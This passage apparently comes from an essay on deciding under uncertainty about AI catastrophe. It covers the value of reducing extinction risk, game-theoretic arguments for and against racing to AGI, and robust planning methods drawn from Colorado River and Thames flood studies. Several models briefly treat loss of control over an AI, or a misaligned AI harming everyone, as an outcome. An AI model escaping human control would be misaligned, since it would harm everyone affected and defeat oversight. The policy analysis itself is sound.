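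Another commenter on *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* pointed out that the biggest risk is not necessarily the best one to work on, because its size has to be multiplied by how much one can change it. The author agreed and knew of no work that estimated this for different projects. The author also accepted that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" would have been a better description of what doesn't matter. That narrower claim is easier to defend, but the two groups' estimates in the eight-week study still differed by more than two orders of magnitude at the end.

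### How other risks affect the value of reducing one

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) shows that reducing the danger to humanity can be less valuable when the danger is greater, although the opposite seems natural. In the paper's simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Surviving the present century is then worth 1/*r* centuries, counting this one. That is five centuries if the risk is a constant 20% per century, because another catastrophe will probably come soon, and 500 if it is 0.2%. The same absolute cut in this century's risk is therefore worth a hundred times less to someone who thinks the constant risk is 20% than to someone who thinks it is 0.2%.

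The risk in *later* centuries drives this result, since the value of surviving this century depends on what comes afterwards. Two people can both put the probability of extinction this century at 20% and value a reduction very differently:

| Extinction risk in each later century | Value of surviving this century | Value of cutting this century's risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 5 years |
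| 2% | 50 centuries | 50 years |
| 0.2% | 500 centuries | 500 years |
| 0.00001% | 10 million centuries | 10 million years |

The last row gives a future of a billion years, which matches Bostrom's figure. This requires assuming that extinction risk becomes tiny after this century and stays tiny.

If later centuries are worth more than this one, reducing risk is worth more, but its value also falls more steeply as the constant risk per century rises. Thorstad finds that if a century's value grows with the square of its distance from today, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the constant risk is 20%, and 49,950 times as much when it is 0.2%.

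The *time of perils* hypothesis, as Thorstad calls it, is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis because pessimists blame today's risk on powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. But the paper sets aside the possibility, important here, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

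In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. Suppose you are 99% sure of the table's first row and give the last row a 1% chance. Surviving this century is then worth about 100,000 centuries in expectation, almost all of it from the last row. Chappell makes an exception for cases where an equally large stake on the other side cancels the first.

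In response, Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to assigning 1% without substantial evidence. The strongest versions of the hypothesis say that risk is 10–20% this century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad does not find it obvious that this combination deserves 1%, or even one in 100,000. Chappell says that the 1% was only an illustration. On the other side, *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Chappell is right that showing that the hypothesis is *probably* false does not make the expected stakes small. But the 1% cannot be derived from the arithmetic, so the two sides still have to argue about a probability.

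### What the argument needs in order to work

First, we have to know whether the action makes the catastrophe less likely. Most people would agree that research on controlling AI does, although some worry that it also helps developers build more powerful systems.

There must also be no comparable stake on the other side. Someone who supports a worldwide halt because extinction would destroy humanity's whole future has to consider whether the powers needed to enforce it could produce a permanent tyranny, which might destroy most of that future's value. If so, the case for a halt depends on whether it would lower the probability of extinction more than it would raise the probability of such a tyranny.

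Finally, the argument may require people to act on very small probabilities. Some thinkers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, though they disagree about where to set it. Thorstad cites thresholds of about one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from Émile Borel, and 5 in 10¹⁶ from Monton. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. They compare this with the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which is high enough to make wearing a helmet sensible.

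Thorstad answers that the small probabilities multiply. If the value of averting the catastrophe also depends on three independent claims about the far future, each with a 1% chance of being true, the one in 100,000 probability falls to one in 100 billion. Borel would ignore a probability that small, but Monton would not.

These thresholds should be compared with the probability that the action prevents a catastrophe, which can be tiny even when p(doom) is high. That probability would be well above all three thresholds for a government that could lower extinction risk by one percentage point, but it might be below Borel's for someone giving $100 to a safety project, even with a p(doom) of 50%.

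## When the choice itself changes the probabilities: the case for racing

People who want their country to race for advanced AI usually reason from what a rival might do. If China races, the United States must race too, or it will face a hostile power with an overwhelming advantage. If China stops, the United States gains by racing, because it will win easily. So the United States should race either way. Companies reason the same way about each other.

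Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to confer "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this passage as the clearest statement of the premise behind racing. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the think tank pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a superintelligence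 plan with over $53 billion of investment.

Many people who argue this way accept that a race is dangerous. They think the danger makes no difference to the choice, because it will exist whether or not they join. If they are right about that, the argument holds at every p(doom).

The case for racing is a dominance argument in which the states are the rival's possible choices. It therefore requires act-independence, the condition that choosing an option does not change the probabilities of the states. But racing might change how the rival behaves, and might also change how likely the technology is to go wrong.

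### Jeffrey's disarmament example

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known example of the problem in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). A nation is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons and knows that its rival will follow its lead. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives these illustrative payoffs:

| Option | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

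War is worse when both sides have nuclear weapons, and peace is better without them because weapons cause accidents. Disarming is 50 points better whether there is war or peace, so it dominates.

But someone who believes in deterrence thinks arming makes war less likely. Suppose they put the probability of war at 10% if the nation arms and 80% if it disarms. Arming is then worth −10 and disarming −30, so they should arm, even though they accept every number in the table.

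Someone who thinks the choice has no effect on the chance of war should still disarm, whatever that chance is. With these payoffs, arming is better only if it lowers the probability of war by more than 50 percentage points. Here the dominance argument supports disarmament and the correction helps the hawks, so the point about act-independence doesn't inherently favour either side of the AI debate.

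### The sure-thing principle

The racing argument relies on what the statistician Leonard Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. Informally, if you would choose an option knowing that an event will happen, and would also choose it knowing that the event won't happen, you should choose it when you don't know which is true. Here the event is that the rival races.

In the formal version, if two options have the same outcome in some state, replacing it with another shared outcome should not change which option you prefer. Only the states in which the options differ should affect your choice.

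Savage required the options and the states to be independent of each other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives a causal version of the principle, which holds only if the act does not change the probabilities of the states. *Decision Theory* shows why the condition is needed with the example of a student who decides not to study, reasoning that studying is wasted effort whether they will pass or fail. The student has ignored the effect of studying on the chance of passing.

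Jeffrey's solution is to weight each outcome by the probability of its state *given the option*, as in the calculation for the deterrence advocate. This rule became known as *evidential decision theory* because it treats an option as evidence about the state, even if the option has no influence on the state. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the option causes.

The textbook chapter illustrates the difference with someone deciding whether to order a third cocktail. People with addictive personalities are more likely to order one and more likely to become smokers. Jeffrey's rule can count against ordering the drink, because ordering it would be evidence that the person will become a smoker. A causal decision theorist would order it, because the drink doesn't cause smoking.

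Evidential and causal decision theorists could disagree about racing if American officials think that Chinese officials reason much as they do. Deciding to hold back would then be evidence that China is holding back too, which an evidential decision theorist would count in favour of restraint. A causal decision theorist would not, unless China could see the decision and respond to it. But if racing leaves less time for safety testing, it *causes* part of the danger, and both theorists would count that against racing.

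### Comparing the risk of racing with the risk of restraint

Suppose that success is worth 100, catastrophe is worth 0, and restraint costs 5 points in either case because it takes time and money.

| Option | Success | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 |
| Restraint | 95 | −5 |

Racing is 5 points better in both columns, so it appears to dominate. But suppose racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and restraint a 10% risk. Racing is then worth 80% × 100 + 20% × 0, or 80. Restraint is worth 90% × 95 + 10% × (−5), or 85, so restraint is better.

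For the general rule, write *r* for p(doom) conditional on racing and *q* for p(doom) conditional on restraint. Then:

- Race: 100 × (1 − *r*)
- Restraint: 100 × (1 − *q*) − 5

Restraint is better when *r* − *q*, the amount by which it reduces the probability of catastrophe, is more than 5 percentage points. The choice depends only on this reduction, not on the level of risk. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 60% but expects restraint to lower it by only two percentage points should therefore race.

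The level matters again if restraint removes a fixed *share* of the risk. If it halves whatever risk there is, it removes more than five points only when the risk of racing is above 10%, so 10% is the break-even probability. Other shares give other break-evens:

| Share of the risk that restraint removes | Break-even p(doom), conditional on racing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% |
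| 90% | 5.6% |

Two people who agree that racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe could reach opposite conclusions about whether to race, because one thinks restraint would remove a tenth of that risk and the other thinks it would remove half. If restraint would raise the risk, for instance by letting a more reckless developer win, racing is better at every level of risk.

The apparent dominance came from using "success" and "catastrophe" as the states, although they are partly results of the choice. We can instead describe states that the choice cannot affect:

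| State | Probability | Race | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe either way | 80% | 100 | 95 |
| Catastrophe only if we race | 10% | 0 | 95 |
| Catastrophe either way | 10% | 0 | −5 |
| Catastrophe only if we hold back | 0% | 100 | −5 |

The expected values are still 80 and 85, but racing no longer dominates, because restraint is much better in the second state, where it prevents a catastrophe that racing would cause. To restore the dominance argument, someone would have to show that this state is impossible.

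### If the choice could change the probabilities by any amount

Suppose we know the payoffs but nothing about how the choice affects the probabilities. Then option A is guaranteed to have at least as high an expected value as option B only if A's worst outcome is at least as good as B's best.

An option's expected value is a weighted average of its outcomes, so it can't be lower than the worst of them or higher than the best. So if A's worst outcome is at least as good as B's best, A's expected value is at least as high as B's, whatever probabilities go with each option.

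Now suppose A's worst outcome is worse than B's best. For all we know, choosing A could make its worst outcome certain, and choosing B could make its best outcome certain. In that case B has the higher expected value, so A's advantage is not guaranteed.

Racing fails the test by a wide margin, because its worst outcome is 0 and the best outcome of restraint is 95. Restraint also fails, as would almost any serious proposal about AI.

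The test is easier to pass if there is a limit on how much the choice can change the probabilities. In the example, a racer who could establish that restraint cannot lower the risk by more than five percentage points would have shown that racing is at least as good as restraint at every level of p(doom).

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In the racers' argument, the uncertain state is what the rival will do. Whether racing is better whatever the rival does depends on which game the two sides are playing.

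In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the popular case for racing as having this structure. In an *assurance game*, also called a trust dilemma, each side does better by racing if the other races but better by holding back if the other holds back. "If they race, we must race" is therefore true in both games, which differ in whether a side also gains by racing when the other stops.

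In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out what separates the two. Two countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the dangers of misuse, loss of control and war.

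A side that accelerates while its rival keeps to a normal pace gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and an assurance game if the loss is larger.

For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25% (all made-up numbers), the gain from accelerating is 20 points.

| | Our result if *c* = 10 | Our result if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
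| Only we accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, accelerating is better by 20 points if the rival accelerates and by 10 if it does not. When *c* is 30, accelerating is still better if the rival accelerates, but 10 points worse if it does not.

The term *c* is the *extra* harm expected from going faster. Any danger that AGI would pose even at a normal pace lowers all four results equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. A government could therefore have a very high p(doom) and still be in a prisoner's dilemma, if it thought speed made little difference to the danger.

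In the assurance game, a government also needs to estimate how likely its rival is to hold back. Accelerating always gains 20 points, but it adds the loss of 30 only if the rival would have held back, because otherwise the rival's acceleration causes that loss anyway. Holding back is therefore better if the chance that the rival holds back is above two-thirds. If the loss, *c*, were 60, the threshold would be one-third. So an argument meant to avoid probabilities still depends on one, though it is a probability about a government's behaviour and not p(doom).

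In the model, a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger, which makes racing look better. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. If the second country's acceleration added more than 20 points to the shared loss in this example, holding back would be better even against a rival that was racing.

They also study a version in which AGI may take many rounds to arrive and countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can then be stable even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* at 10, accelerating alone has a net gain of 10 points if AGI arrives in the current round. If there is a 90% chance that it will not, a country that must commit to one pace will prefer the normal one as long as it earns about 1.1 points more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating does. If the chance is only 50%, the normal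 pace has to earn 10 points more. In such cases, expecting AGI soon strengthens the argument for racing.

### Models with a larger catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe must be before a country would choose to pause out of self-interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban. In the model, racing raises a country's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of losing control of the AI if that country wins. Pausing means developing with maximum safety, so a country that pauses can still win, with no risk of losing control if it does. If the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and losing control harms both countries by *C*.

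The paper plots two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, its formulas imply that each of two evenly matched countries does better by racing, whatever its rival does, if *C* is below about 1.6, and by pausing, whatever its rival does, if *C* is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds, the countries are in an assurance game. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a racer is then less sure that extra speed will bring victory.

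The results also differ between the leader and the country behind. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both chose the same strategy, and *C* is 2. Then, whatever the other country does, the leader does better by pausing and the country behind does better by racing. So "we should race in either case" can be true for the country behind and false for the leader, even if they agree about all the risks.

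The 15% figure is a weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one by AI Impacts that did not ask researchers to assume a race. The model's input should also be the difference between the risk of racing and the risk of pausing. If pausing left a 5% risk and nothing else changed, the lower threshold would rise from about 1.6 to 2.7.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can stop advancing their technology at any time but can't restart. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the most capable technology risks a disaster that ends all profits permanently, and this risk disappears once both companies stop. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a company continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The two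 companies can therefore begin in something like a prisoner's dilemma and move into an assurance game as the technology becomes more dangerous.

If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both eventually stop, but possibly very late. In one of the paper's examples, the companies stop at an accumulated disaster risk of about 22% if they always split the market evenly. If market share depends moderately on who is ahead, they can continue until the accumulated risk is about 78%. These companies care about disaster only because it ends their profits, so a government that also counted the harm to everyone else would want them to stop sooner.

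If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. This is one reason verification matters so much to proposals for a mutual pause. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster if each company thinks it fairly likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, even when both are in fact rational.

Fudenberg and Koh open with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would call for a pause that all his competitors joined, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said, "I would prefer that." A preference for a mutual pause fits both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also wish that everyone would hold back. Hassabis's answer is better evidence of an assurance game because he was asked what he would do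 if the others paused.

Other modelling choices make racing more attractive. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control. Repeated rounds helped cooperation in the earlier RAND model but hurt it in this one, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single game.

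### How the premises for racing raise its dangers

Katzke and Futerman try to show that racers' own assumptions should lead them to expect a race to be dangerous. The two assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this, and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption.

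If both are true, a country that is losing the race has a strong reason to attack before it loses. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the leader to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be little reason to race against it. The leader might keep its project secret, but a project this large would be hard to hide. Finally, the rival might believe it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

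The premise of decisive advantage also makes loss of control more worrying. An AI that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous if nobody controlled it. AI would probably have to improve very fast for one country to get that far ahead before others could catch up or intervene, and this would leave little time to develop methods of control. An AI that stayed under control would still give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race.

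In the decision table, war and loss of control raise the probability of catastrophe if a country races, and the concentration of power lowers the value of winning, perhaps to well below 100. Both effects weaken the case for racing. Rejecting the premise that the winner gains a decisive advantage would avoid this argument, but it would also remove the main reason to race.

But the argument shows only that a race is dangerous. Whether a country should race depends on how much of that danger it could remove by holding back. If its rival would continue alone, much of the risk of losing control would remain. Katzke and Futerman therefore rely on cooperation. They argue that the dangers make the race an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

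### The racers' best reply

A racer can drop the claim of dominance and argue instead that racing lowers the total risk. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and its leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, and American leaders consider any Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction. Racing then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and restraint a 20% risk, so racing is better.

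This reasoning is valid and compares the right two quantities, but its conclusion depends on the numbers. If the race itself added a 12% risk of a catastrophic war, the total risk from racing would rise to about 21%, more than the 20% from restraint. Restraint would also be better if it made China less likely to build superintelligence, so that the 20% fell to 8%. The conclusion also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose a Chinese superintelligence under control would be a third as bad as extinction, and China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The expected harm of restraint would then be equivalent to an 8% chance of extinction, which is less than the 10% from racing.

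Some advocates of racing also dispute the claim that a race makes war more likely. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. If Kreps is right, some of the extra risk that Katzke and Futerman attribute to racing should be counted as a risk of not racing.

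*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) offers a more general defence, although Tan regards the race as a problem to solve. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first takes nearly the whole prize. If the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same loss whoever deployed it, so the loss cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Making the catastrophe worse therefore does not discourage anyone from going first. It only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect the result to be worse than if nobody had.

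The loss from catastrophe cancels out because the probability of ruin is again act-independent, meaning it is the same whether a player waits or deploys. If *D* is the loss from catastrophe, holding back reduces the expected loss by (*r* − *q*) × *D*, which is zero for any *D* when the two risks are equal. But if holding back lowers the risk by even one in a thousand and *D* is 10,000 points, it reduces the expected loss by 10 points, twice what restraint gives up in the earlier example. The larger the catastrophe, the closer the two risks must be for the defence to work.

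Tan's assumption is most plausible late in a race, when a rival is about to deploy a similar system whatever anyone else does. It is much less plausible for a leader who is years ahead and could use the time for safety work. Tan attributes part of the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to this difference in timing, since their model describes the choice before a race begins and Tan's describes a race already under way.

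Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and giving the loser a share of the winner's prize. Both remedies make deploying first less attractive, so they could change a player's decision even if that player remained convinced that waiting would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

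## How water and climate planners test whether a strategy is robust

The arguments for racing and for restraint depend on unknown numbers, such as how much of the danger restraint would remove. Water planners have a similar problem. A reservoir can last a century, and nobody knows how much rain will fall in 2060 or how many people will want the water. Planners used to make a single projection of demand, estimate supply from the historical record, and pick the cheapest way to close the gap. Climate change has made that record a poor guide, so some planners now start with a strategy, look for the conditions in which it would fail, and then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about.

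Water and climate planners want a *robust* strategy, one that performs acceptably over a wide, stated range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

### Robust Decision Making step by step

The best-known method is RAND's *Robust Decision Making*, or RDM. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to reach better decisions, not to make better predictions. A study goes through four steps, usually more than once:

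1. **Agree on the problem.** Analysts meet the people who will make the decision or live with it. Together they list the goals, the options, the uncertainties outside their control, and a model that connects all of these. They don't have to agree on probabilities.
2. **Run every strategy in many futures.** Each future is one combination of values for the uncertainties. A study may have hundreds or thousands of them.
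3. **Find the conditions in which each strategy fails.** The aim is a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes.
4. **Revise the strategies and repeat.** The analysts also add new futures, to see whether the revised strategies fail in them.

The earlier choice between racing and restraint is a small example. Restraint gives up 5 points on the 0-to-100 scale. The two uncertainties are the risk of catastrophe if we race and the share of that risk that restraint would remove, which is negative if restraint would let a more reckless developer win. Three made-up values for each uncertainty give nine futures, and the table shows how many points better or worse restraint does than racing in each.

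| Risk of catastrophe if we race | Restraint adds 10% to the risk | Restraint removes 20% of the risk | Restraint removes 50% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5.5 | −4 | −2.5 |
| 20% | −7 | −1 | +5 |
| 50% | −10 | +5 | +20 |

If failing means doing worse than racing, restraint fails in six of the nine futures. A short description of the failures is "restraint adds to the risk, or the risk from racing is only 5%". This fits five of the six failures and none of the successes. Analysts call the share of failures that a description fits its *coverage*, here 83%, and the share of the futures it fits that are failures its *density*, here 100%. In a real study, with a dozen uncertainties and thousands of futures, an algorithm searches for such descriptions.

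Analysts can revise a strategy with a *hedging action*, which improves the result if the bad conditions occur, or a *shaping action*, which makes those conditions less likely. For a country considering restraint, a treaty with inspections would be a shaping action because a reckless rival would find it harder to take the lead.

The study shows the conditions under which each strategy fails and what it would cost to avoid those failures. It can't prove that a strategy is always best, because the analysts may have left out a future that matters. A strategy that fails in six of the nine futures doesn't necessarily have a two-in-three chance of failing, since nobody has said that the nine futures are equally likely.

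The map can still narrow a disagreement. Two people with very different p(doom)s can both accept the table, then discover that they mainly disagree about whether a rival would take advantage of restraint. Intelligence about the rival might help answer that more specific question. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, calls this back-and-forth between discussion and modelling "deliberation with analysis".

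### The Colorado River Basin Study

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. An agreement from 1922 divides 15 million acre-feet of its water a year among seven US states, and a treaty from 1944 gives another 1.5 million to Mexico. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot, and is about 1.2 million litres.)

In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began to study whether the river could meet these commitments until 2060. The Bureau asked RAND to try RDM on the problem, then adopted it for the study itself. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) describe the work in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*. Some of them carried it out, so their account is not an outside assessment.

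The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs to make 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records, some from evidence about the climate before records began, and some from climate models. For each future, the analysts ran the Bureau's existing planning model of the river, which simulated 12 reservoirs month by month.

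They concentrated on two tests. The upper states had to let at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow down to the lower states, averaged over ten years. The surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet.

The current way of managing the river failed both tests in many futures. Lake Mead was in danger when the river's long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow also averaged less than 13 million over an eight-year drought. The historical record includes such conditions. In the climate projections, all of which were at least 2°F warmer, they occurred when precipitation was below 105% of its historical average, so the lower states could run short even if slightly more rain and snow fell than in the past.

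The upper states' test failed under a long decline in flow that appeared only in the climate projections, so a planner who relied on the historical record would have missed this danger.

The states and other interested groups then put together four packages of measures. One focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third included every measure from either of those packages, and the fourth included only the measures in both. Each year in the simulations, a manager checked the level of Lake Mead, the level of Lake Powell upstream, and the flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set values, the manager started the next measure on the package's list.

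None of the packages was best in every respect. In futures with declining supply, the reliability package and the all-inclusive one did most to keep Lake Mead from falling critically low, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The package of common measures limited the cost and avoided the most controversial projects, but had less potential to prevent shortages.

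The states began developing the measures they were least likely to regret without first settling which package was best. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, list urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination among the options that consistently improved the system. The states could delay other projects, such as seawater desalination, until there was evidence that the basin needed more investment.

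In later work, Evan Bloom of RAND compared these flexible strategies with two fixed ones. Carrying on as before did badly in dry futures, and building everything at once wasted money in wet ones. The flexible strategies did reasonably well at both extremes, but they still led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. A manager can't tell at the time whether a few dry years are the start of a permanent decline.

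Bloom also simulated how quickly a planner would learn. The planner begins in 2012 with a 50% probability that supply will decline, a 25% probability that it will decline severely, and a 25% probability that it will do neither. In the example, flow stays near its historical average until 2020 and then falls severely. By 2040 the planner has ruled out the favourable futures but still isn't sure that the decline is severe. Under Bloom's illustrative plan, planners in a basin on a fairly dry path would add 2.1 million acre-feet a year of supply or savings by 2030. They would then review the evidence and, if the decline seemed severe, raise the total to more than 3.6 million over the next decade.

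Some futures were too dry for any of the packages. Groves and colleagues worked out the best strategy for each probability of a severe decline, and found that at around 30% the study's options would probably not be enough. The basin would then need bigger changes, such as water markets, new pricing or new technology. The 30% figure is a break-even probability like the ones calculated earlier. People using RDM still have to think about probabilities, but only after they know which probability matters and roughly what value would change the decision. The states don't need to agree on an exact figure if they can agree that the probability is well above or well below 30%.

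By 2022 the basin was in a drought of unexpected length and severity, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022).

### A climate policy with no universal winner

Groves and colleagues also describe a study by Edmundo Molina-Perez, who used RDM to look for policies that would keep global warming below 2°C until 2100. The study compared seven mixtures of carbon taxes and subsidies with a baseline of no additional action. Twelve models of the climate's response, each paired with 300 combinations of assumptions about technology, gave 3,600 futures.

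Each policy worked best in a different part of the map. When rich and poor regions set their own carbon taxes and subsidies, warming was most likely to stay below 2°C in futures where the climate was not very sensitive to emissions. A policy with international funding for clean technology could meet the target in futures where clean energy was a poor substitute for fossil fuels. In most of the futures where clean technology was hard to transfer to poorer countries, no policy met the target at an acceptable cost.

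Molina-Perez therefore proposed rules for moving from one policy to another, starting with separate carbon taxes and adding more international cooperation as conditions required. The study also found that uncertainty about technology affected the results as much as uncertainty about the climate, so testing the policies only against different climate models would not have been enough.

### How wrong can the estimate be?

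*Info-gap analysis*, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before the result becomes unacceptable. The analyst needs a model, a minimum acceptable performance, and a description of how reality might depart from the estimate (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2026).

In its simplest form, a plan's robustness is how far the true value can be from the estimate, in either direction, before the plan stops being acceptable. Suppose engineers expect a river to carry 15 units of water a year and are considering two dams. Dam A copes well with drought but floods easily, so it works for any flow from 12 to 16 units. Dam B works from 13.5 to 20 units.

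| Best estimate of the flow | Robustness of dam A | Robustness of dam B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the estimated flow is 15 units, dam A fails if the actual flow is more than 1 unit above that, and dam B fails if it is more than 1.5 units below, so B is more robust. If the estimate is 14, A is more robust. But whatever the estimate, B works over a wider range of flows than A (6.5 units compared with 4).

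Info-gap analysis is appealing because analysts don't have to assign probabilities to the errors in their estimates. But the result can depend on the estimate the analyst starts from, and critics have argued that this makes the method unsuitable when the best estimate is little more than a guess. In the AI debate, people dispute the best estimate itself. If a policy does badly both when the danger is very low and when it is very high, someone who starts from a p(doom) of 0.1% and someone who starts from 20% could reach different conclusions about how robust it is.

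The difficulty mostly disappears if a plan fails only when p(doom) is too high, or only when it is too low. Suppose one safeguard becomes unacceptable when p(doom) exceeds 25% and another when it exceeds 30%. The second is more robust for any starting estimate below 25%.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

Planners who expect to learn more later can decide in advance how to respond. In an *adaptive pathways* plan, they work out how bad conditions can get before each measure stops working, and which measures could follow it. They choose *signposts*, which are conditions to monitor, and *triggers*, which are the values at which they will take the next step. The simulated managers on the Colorado followed a simple version of this, with reservoir levels as signposts.

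London's flood defences are a well-known example. A storm surge in 1953 killed 307 people in England, but the Thames Barrier, which protects the city from such surges, did not come into operation until 1982. Planners who waited until the sea was dangerously high before deciding what to build next would probably be decades late, but building for the worst case now might mean spending billions on defences that nobody needed.

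The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defences in England, published its *Thames Estuary 2100* plan in 2012. The plan is based on a sea level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but engineers could adapt it to a rise in extreme water levels of up to 2.7 metres. Under the plan, the agency postpones the most expensive decision, whether to upgrade the Thames Barrier or build a new one further downstream. Meanwhile it maintains the existing defences, tries to keep land available for future ones, and monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and building on the floodplain.

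When the agency updated the plan in 2023, it moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for a decision about the Barrier itself from 2050 to 2040.

A plan like this works only if the warning comes early enough. Suppose a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build and the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year. The trigger has to be at least 30 centimetres below the dangerous level. If the rise speeds up to 2 centimetres a year after the trigger, those 30 centimetres give only 15 years of warning, and the barrier will be 15 years late. Planners therefore have to allow for the fastest plausible change after the trigger, as well as the change they expect.

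### A lake with an unknown threshold

Waiting for evidence is more dangerous when the evidence might be the disaster itself. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) studies a town beside a clear lake. Development would make the town richer but add phosphorus to the water. Above some unknown concentration, the lake suddenly turns cloudy and may never recover.

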